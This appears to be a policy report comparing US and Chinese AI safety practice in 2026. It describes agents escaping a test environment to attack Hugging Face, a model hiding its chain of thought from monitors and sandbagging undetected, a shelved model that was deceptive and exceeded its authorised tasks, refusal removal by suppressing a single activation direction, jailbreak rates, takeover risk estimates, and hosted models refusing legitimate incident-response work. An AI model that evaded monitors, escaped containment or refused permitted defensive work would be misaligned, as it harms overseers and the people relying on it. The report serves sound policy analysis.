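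Leading Chinese AI companies still rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to only 31 models, nine of which had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

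The 3.6% figure may make Chinese companies look worse than they are now. The count goes back to 2021, before most developers anywhere tested for dangerous abilities, and it gives every release the same weight. Companies may also test without publishing, and China's content rules already require them to send assessments to the CAC. But a hospital or foreign government can't use unpublished tests to judge what a model can do. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Z.ai was disclosing more about how it assesses risks, although its reviewers found that companies' disclosures in general still fell short.

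### Graylin and Triolo on the Shanghai conference

Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo attended the July 2026 conference in Shanghai for Asia Society and gave different accounts of Chinese safety work in a report by Graylin and colleagues. Graylin found that the leading laboratories treated safety as compliance with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. He found little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, and almost none at the laboratories to loss of control, although some safety institutions were taking more interest.

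Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing. This is plausible, since thorough tests of an agent can use a lot of computing power, but the argument also suits people who want the controls lifted. A company that cared a great deal about these risks could reserve some of its existing computing power for testing, and a company given more chips might use them to train a bigger model instead.

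Triolo was struck by how much had changed in a year. China has spread its AI safety work across many organisations, as it does with semiconductors and biotechnology, so he now thinks foreign observers were asking the wrong question when they asked where its AI safety institute was. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched at the 2025 Paris summit (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025), is itself a network.

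He sees the work as divided between Shanghai and Beijing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds testing tools, including OpenCompass, which runs models through hundreds of benchmarks. Because the laboratory also trains large models, its staff know how training choices can affect a model's behaviour and how a test can go wrong. In Beijing, Tsinghua University works on international standards for evaluation, while Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies which risks deserve testing, including existential ones. Zeng's group worked on *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) with researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

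This is a real change from 2024, when CAICT's tests covered areas such as gender bias, "public order and morality" and violent content, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Triolo also recognises the network's main weakness, which is that the Shanghai laboratory develops models, takes government support and does business, yet may evaluate its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can demand to see another company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. Zhou Bowen now heads TC260's working group, which gives the laboratory more influence over standards but does not make it more independent.

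Graylin and Triolo were partly describing different groups. Graylin's harshest findings are about companies and regulators, while Triolo's most hopeful ones are about research institutes. Both accounts can be true, because a country can have good evaluators whom its companies ignore. They leave open whether the institutes change what companies release. Moonshot's filtering and Z.ai's staged release both came after the conference, so Graylin's picture of the laboratories may already be slightly out of date. Neither case clearly supports Triolo, because both companies acted voluntarily and neither is known to have acted on an institute's findings.

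The best evidence for Triolo's view would be a company delaying or changing a release because an outside evaluator found something dangerous and the finding was made public. Z.ai could provide such evidence by publishing what its security partners found in GLM-5.3 and what it did in response. It would also help to know how many of each company's main models released from 2026 onwards had published results at launch, and how many staff and chips each company gives to tests that no regulator requires. If those numbers stayed close to zero while the institutes kept producing benchmarks, Graylin would be right about the part that matters most for safety.

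The CAC could also require this work by adding biological weapons and loss of control to the 31 risks its review of public chatbots now covers, and by setting a pass mark much stricter than 90%. Companies would then have to work on catastrophic risk even if they still treated safety as compliance, as Graylin says they do.

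## Catastrophic-risk work in the United States

No federal law requires American developers to test models for biological-weapons or loss-of-control risks before release, so the United States also relies heavily on what its companies choose to do. The leading ones do more than their Chinese counterparts. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training of its strongest models to make the training safer, and it shelved a new model that did badly in alignment tests. The same year, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, partly because its competitors might not stop. Working at the frontier gives companies more reason both to study catastrophic risks and to hurry.

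### Three companies' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. OpenAI chose them because it can measure them and because each could plausibly cause severe harm that would be hard to undo and was not possible with the tools of 2021. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

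Each capability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that AI makes models improve five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

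OpenAI makes these judgements itself. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version came out in September 2025, works similarly. It sets "critical capability levels", with an earlier alert below each one so staff have time to prepare. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews a safety case before its own staff use them at large scale.

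Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, relies instead on a roadmap for safety work and on risk reports, some of which get outside review. The policy also recommends measures for the whole industry, including a level of security meant to stop most thefts by the best state-backed hackers. Anthropic no longer promises to reach that level on its own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

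| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, evading human control | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| What happens before release | Safeguards that management judges sufficient | Review of a safety case | Assessment of the risks, which Anthropic publishes in risk reports |
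| When development must stop | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No general rule | No general rule since February 2026 |

The companies also learn from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that it took some of its criteria from Meta and that its safety reports parallel Anthropic's. Competition at the frontier can therefore spread safety practices, at least when copying them takes little effort.

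### From test result to release: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's model Astra shows how a framework can affect a release. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that early tests of its Astra model could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

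Further tests removed most of the doubt. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts set it against a hardened browser, it built an attack that took control of the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical.

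In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has filters outside the model and watches for suspicious accounts, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, the refusal rate alone would be a poor reason to release a model this good at hacking.

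OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left them a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not give the number of tests in that post. If there were 100, the result would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 3%.

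On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems.

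OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and overall Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But the good test results are less reassuring because a model that can hide its reasoning might also hide that it has recognised a test.

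The framework led OpenAI to delay Astra, restrict access to it and spend money on monitoring. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, decided which safeguards would be sufficient and then judged that its own were, while it was preparing to sell the model.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's first pause had as much to do with an accident as with its framework. In July 2026, OpenAI reduced its agents' safeguards for a hacking test to see their full abilities. The agents escaped from the test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the escaped model, because OpenAI had underestimated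 it.

This was a failure of the foresight that frameworks are supposed to provide. A threshold does little good if the company misjudges which models are close to it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models its staff used and on its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and by delaying its largest planned run until August 28. It now checks a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI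 estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI paused again within weeks. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that its strongest models continually tested the containment. Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

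During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. A check before release may come too late, because a model can escape or attack other systems while still in training. OpenAI would like the documents to be as rigorous as safety cases in other dangerous industries, but calls that standard "an aspirational north star". Engineers can support a safety case for an aircraft with decades of experience of how metal fails, while each new AI model may behave in ways that the last one did not.

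The clearest case of safety tests stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 suggests that OpenAI did not care only about speed, but it may also have had a commercial motive, since a deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions could have driven away business customers.

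The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks. Graylin estimates that Chinese models are two to three months behind American ones, so OpenAI could pause without giving up the American lead over China. It had less time to spare against American competitors. No one knows how long a company would wait if a safety problem took a year to solve.

There are also doubts about who does this work inside OpenAI. In August, the Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Outside evaluators could make such disputes less important. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the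 company. The evaluators would be most useful if they could publish findings that OpenAI disliked.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company itself gave competition as a reason, which is direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety policy.

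The argument behind the decision is not foolish. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are level in the race. If the careful company reaches a dangerous capability first, the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and if the careless company does, it is 10%. With equal chances of winning, the overall risk is 6%. If the careful company pauses and the careless one continues, the risk rises to 10%. But if the careless company pauses as well and both use the time to improve their safeguards, the risk might fall to 3%. Let p be the probability that it follows. Pausing is then safer when

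3p + 10(1 − p) < 6

which means that p must be above 4/7, or about 57%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. Anthropic's conclusion depends on the assumptions that it is safer than its rivals and that they would be unlikely to follow its example if it paused. It has a commercial interest in believing both. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a pause could persuade a government to act.

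Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* took the broken commitments more seriously, as a question of whether people can trust the company. Both have a point. Anthropic did give that warning, but a promise to stop is most valuable when a company has the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the race was speeding up.

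The change left some restraints in place. GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards. TIME reported that the company still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition is hard to meet when several companies are almost level, because each can say it is not the leader.

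In November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the withdrawn promise. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so signing did not imply agreement about what Anthropic should have done instead. Anthropic's main answer is still its February argument that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would build the same systems, but critics object that every company in a race can say this.

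When OpenAI adopted its current framework, AiNews reported that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has since proposed limits for all leading developers, who would have to show at each new threshold that their safeguards were adequate. It said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify where the thresholds would be or what a company would have to do to pass.

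Competition has therefore weakened promises about the future more than current safety work. Both companies still pay for tests and monitoring, which help them sell agents to cautious customers, but neither has bound itself to a long pause that its rivals could ignore.

### What the federal government does

The federal government supports research on catastrophic risks but leaves most decisions to the developers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (explaining those workings), control, and resistance to attack. It also proposed a competition in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

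The plan's testing recommendations focus on national security. The government would evaluate whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House also wanted to require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

CAISI leads the unclassified tests. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to evaluate both foreign and American models, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The department did not name loss of control as an example, although China's TC260 lists it as a risk.

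CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but it cannot block the release. Trump's June 2026 order provides for early government access to models, but this is also voluntary. If a developer refuses, officials have little information beyond what the company publishes and what they can learn from the released model.

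Opponents of stricter rules have also used the race with China as an argument. According to Transformer, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a 2024 bill requiring safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Talk of a race also affects safety work in China. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

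Under the frontier-first strategy, the federal government has done less on catastrophic risk than the leading companies have. It has paid for some research and testing, mostly on dangers that a foreign enemy could exploit, and has avoided imposing requirements that might slow American developers.

### State laws and the bills in Congress

In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects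 employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

California's definition of catastrophe is much broader than OpenAI's. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and it includes cases where a model evades its developer's control. A disaster that killed 200 people would meet the state's definition but not OpenAI's.

SB 53 partly turns voluntary promises into legal duties, since a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so a strict framework creates more legal risk than a vague one. Anthropic changed its policy less than two months after the law took effect and gave competition as the reason. Even so, the law could encourage other companies to promise less, because it penalizes only broken promises.

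Law can also broaden what companies work on. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. A year later, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks in the European code.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Hochul and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, but the New York law requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee them. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires a company to get approval before it releases a model.

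Some members of Congress want to go further. A news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office in August 2026 linked plans for an "AI Kill Switch" bill to security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In Meta's case, a model under development hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its environment. Visible failures therefore lead to demands for regulation in a frontier-first country too, even when they happen in a laboratory.

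By December 4, there were three major proposals, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
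| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions by models, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Any of the three proposals would end the present arrangement, in which the developer has the final word. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem Anthropic described, because its limit would apply to every American company and so would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage. It would not bind Chinese companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still normally need President Trump's signature.

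### Ideological bias in federal purchases

The federal government has been more willing to set conditions on what models say. On the day the Action Plan appeared, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate about history and science and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

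This is content control, although some of it overlaps with reliability work, since a model that invents historical facts is a bad product for any government office. The political part is easier to see in the order's choice of example. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour but mentions no conservative one, so an official judging neutrality under it knows which kind of bias worries the president.

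The order is much weaker than China's content rules. It applies to products the government buys, and a company that refuses to comply can still sell its chatbot to everyone else. The White House budget office's guidance of December 2025 lets sellers show compliance largely through documents about how their models work, and it has no equivalent of China's bank of 2,000 test questions. However, a company may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers. If it changes its main model to keep a large contract, the order will also affect what private users read.

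Politics explains this order better than national strategy does, because political neutrality does little to help a country build the most capable model. Trump had campaigned against diversity programmes, and government purchasing was a convenient way to act on that, since the US constitution makes it much harder for a government to dictate what private companies publish.

### Comparing laboratories with the safety index

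The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison between American and Chinese companies. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff used public documents and a questionnaire for the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A panel of outside experts then graded each company on a scale where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1.

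| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.98 |

If we count Google DeepMind as American, the five American companies scored about 1.87 on average and the three Chinese companies scored 1.04. But the gap between Anthropic's and Meta's scores was almost twice as large as the gap between the national averages. Even the best companies scored badly on existential safety, where the panel looked for credible plans to keep control of systems more capable than people.

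The index rewards openness, which disadvantages Chinese companies because they send assessments to a regulator and less often publish voluntary safety policies. The areas it grades reflect the concerns of the institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence. An index that gave more weight to labelling fake images or meeting legal requirements could rank Chinese companies higher. The grades also predate the main events of 2026, including Anthropic's new policy, OpenAI's pauses and Moonshot's filtering of its training data.

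xAI and Meta scored about the same as Z.ai, despite sharing a national strategy with Anthropic. The three highest scorers were also among the developers with the most capable models, as the capability explanation predicts. But for years before their models became dangerous, all three had employed researchers who worried about catastrophic risks, and those researchers may account for some of the lead.

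## Which strategy leaves a country safer

The safety index compares how careful companies are, not how safe their countries are. Supporters of deployment-first strategies think experience with AI is the best protection against its dangers. Critics answer that experience comes too late when the damage is irreversible, and that governments should focus on the worst harms the strongest models could cause.

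### The case for wide use

Users do things with a product that its developers never thought of, so wide use exposes faults that testing misses. OpenAI has long defended gradual release on these grounds. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) for releasing less powerful versions of the technology first, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

OpenAI tried gradual release with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the largest version 264 days after announcing the model, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Moonshot moved much faster with Kimi K3 in July 2026, publishing the weights eleven days after opening the model to users of its own service. That left enough time to hear about common faults but hardly enough to study rare ones.

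Laboratories also learn less from gradual release when their private models are far ahead of their public ones. OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found that a research model used only by its own staff was mainly responsible. Public use could have revealed similar behavior in earlier models, but it could not have revealed anything about this one.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also distinguish a model's capability from its power, meaning what people let it control. In their view, an agent that misunderstands its instructions would usually fail at unimportant jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. They prefer a policy of resilience, which means having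 many defenders, avoiding single points of failure and recovering quickly from attacks.

The attack on Hugging Face counts against part of this argument, because the agents spread through several of its internal clusters over a weekend even though nobody there had adopted them or given them any power. But the recovery supports the case for resilience, since a company that had never deployed AI would probably have recovered more slowly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company was already using language models to sort its security alerts, which helped it detect the intrusion. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

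Klaassen and McDonald (2026) focus mainly on public trust in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They follow Jeffrey Ding in tying national power to the spread of AI, and recommend winning trust through independent testing, a public say in how organisations use AI, and help for workers who lose out.

Their evidence on trust doesn't fully support this. They cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. But they attribute Chinese trust mostly to decades in which digital technology visibly improved daily life, so a country can evidently gain that trust without doing the testing first. Trust can also make faults harder to catch. If an AI doctor sees 3,000 patients a day and is right 93% of the time, it will give 210 wrong diagnoses a day, and patients who trust it are less likely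 to ask for a second opinion.

Deployment-first policy might also help a country avoid a race, since a government that doesn't need the best model has less reason to hurry. But fear of a rival's model can still push it to compete. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. The security entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi said China needed its own Mythos. By October, Chinese companies were trying to build such models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

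### Failures that allow no second attempt

Learning from mistakes works only if people survive them and can still correct the system. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, and for biological weapons that evidence could be an attack.

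Testing before release is meant to show what a model can do before it causes harm, but it has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. Supporters of wide use could argue for relying on experience instead. This would be reasonable if an undetected ability were likely to show up first in a small accident, but someone using it for an attack would have no reason to begin with a minor one.

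Paul Christiano gave a more urgent warning in November 2026. He helped invent the method of training models from human feedback, led AI safety at the US government's testing institute, and has just joined OpenAI's board. In lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that ordinary people or even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen can stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He is concerned partly because training rewards models for high scores, so they may learn to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

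Christiano also thinks the danger could arise before release. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, user complaints would give no warning, because there would be no users yet.

An OpenAI board member told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year. He put the risk of a takeover over the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If both estimates cover the same twelve months, and only such a system could take over, he must think there is about a 30% chance that it would take over if it existed. A reader can therefore disagree with him about how soon superintelligence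 will arrive, how likely it would be to take over, or both.

These are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a clever system in a data centre still has to act through people and machines that can resist it. The July attack supports Christiano on one point, since an unreleased system did cause harm outside its laboratory, but people were able to stop it.

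Christiano's warning is also a poor argument for a frontier-first strategy. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears, China could steal a superintelligence during development, and its developers could no longer risk slowing down. He also thinks no single current method is more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control. Being first to build one does little for a country's safety if the country can't control it.

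Researchers need access to the strongest models to study their dangers, but a government can arrange that access without trying to lead in AI development, as Britain has done. The case for catastrophic-risk work is therefore stronger than the case for the frontier-first strategy that American officials have chosen.

### What refusal training can and can't do

If everyday safety work also protected people against catastrophes, a deployment-first country could prepare for them largely without intending to. Refusal training is a good test of whether it does, because Chinese companies already do a lot of it for political reasons. Developers show a model many requests that it should decline, and it learns to decline similar ones. They can use this method for questions about nerve gas as well as separatism.

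Refusals on different subjects appear to share a mechanism inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models, including several from Alibaba, and found that a single pattern of internal activity controlled refusal in each. Suppressing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A company that can train a model to refuse political questions therefore already has the basic technique for making it refuse dangerous biology questions, though it still needs biologists to write good examples.

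The same finding explains why refusals protect open-weight models poorly. Anyone with the weights and some skill can suppress the pattern and remove refusals on many subjects at once. Even without access to the weights, Concordia AI's testers badly weakened DeepSeek's safeguards by adjusting their prompts. Although a regulator may accept an occasional embarrassing answer about history, even rare failures can be dangerous when someone planning an attack may need only one useful answer.

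Refusal training also does little to prevent loss of control. It teaches a model which user requests to decline, but a model that rewrites its own shutdown script is not responding to a forbidden request. This may help explain why Concordia AI saw progress against misuse but none against loss of control.

### Limits on what agents can touch

Permissions carry over better because they limit the damage whatever the reason for an agent's mistake. If a bank lets an agent pay out at most 1,000 yuan a day, it can't lose more than that through the agent's own payments, whether the agent misreads an invoice, falls for a fraud or pursues a goal of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend giving AI systems the least access they need.

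The agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software for processing uploads. They then collected passwords and other credentials, which let them move between clusters. The company closed the weaknesses, replaced the credentials, tightened its rules on what could run, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes. Any company might take the same measures after an ordinary theft of customer data, and they also make it harder for an escaped AI to spread.

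But permissions depend on software, which has flaws. OpenAI's Astra used two previously unknown flaws in a browser test, so a limit that contains one model may not contain its successor. Research agents are especially hard to restrict because they need to run code and train other models, which are among the abilities a cautious engineer would most want to withhold. Permissions also do nothing to stop a terrorist from acting on useful advice from a chatbot.

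### What incident reports can teach

A reporting system built for common failures can also reveal dangerous ones. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion within days, before it knew which model was responsible, and OpenAI later traced the attack to its own evaluations. The public learned that AI agents had escaped from a laboratory because Hugging Face reported what at first looked like an unusual hacking case. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne, China and the United States set up a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents, so the two countries may now share some of this information.

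Reports can't cover what nobody notices, and OpenAI was not monitoring the research model that escaped. When most reports concern everyday faults, we also learn little from them about rare harms. Near misses, such as an escape that does little damage, are more useful, but only if enough of them happen before a disaster.

Suppose each escape has a 1 in 50 chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The first ten then have an 82% chance of all being harmless, and engineers and regulators can learn a lot from them. If more capable models raise the risk to 1 in 3, the chance of ten harmless escapes falls below 2%. A country with excellent incident reports could therefore still be unprepared if models improved quickly, because the reports would mostly be about weaker models.

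### Open weights and the Hugging Face intrusion

Open-weight release is the hardest case because it helps both defenders and attackers. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion, its staff first used leading models through commercial services. These models refused to work with the real attack commands and malicious code because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

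Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model received even more attention than the attack. Safety work reduced safety in this case, since the refusals stopped a defender and did nothing to stop the attacker. But Hugging Face said this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could instead give verified investigators an emergency mode with fewer refusals, or license a private copy to companies that need one. Either option would help defenders without releasing the weights to everyone.

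Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all users worldwide. That response was crude, but Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.2 because it has no way to switch off every copy.

Open weights also reduce how long caution at the frontier can delay the spread of dangerous abilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. If an American company holds back a dangerous ability, others may be able to download a model with a similar one within a year. They may still struggle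 to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which is too many for a small hospital or most amateur criminals.

### China's debate over model exports

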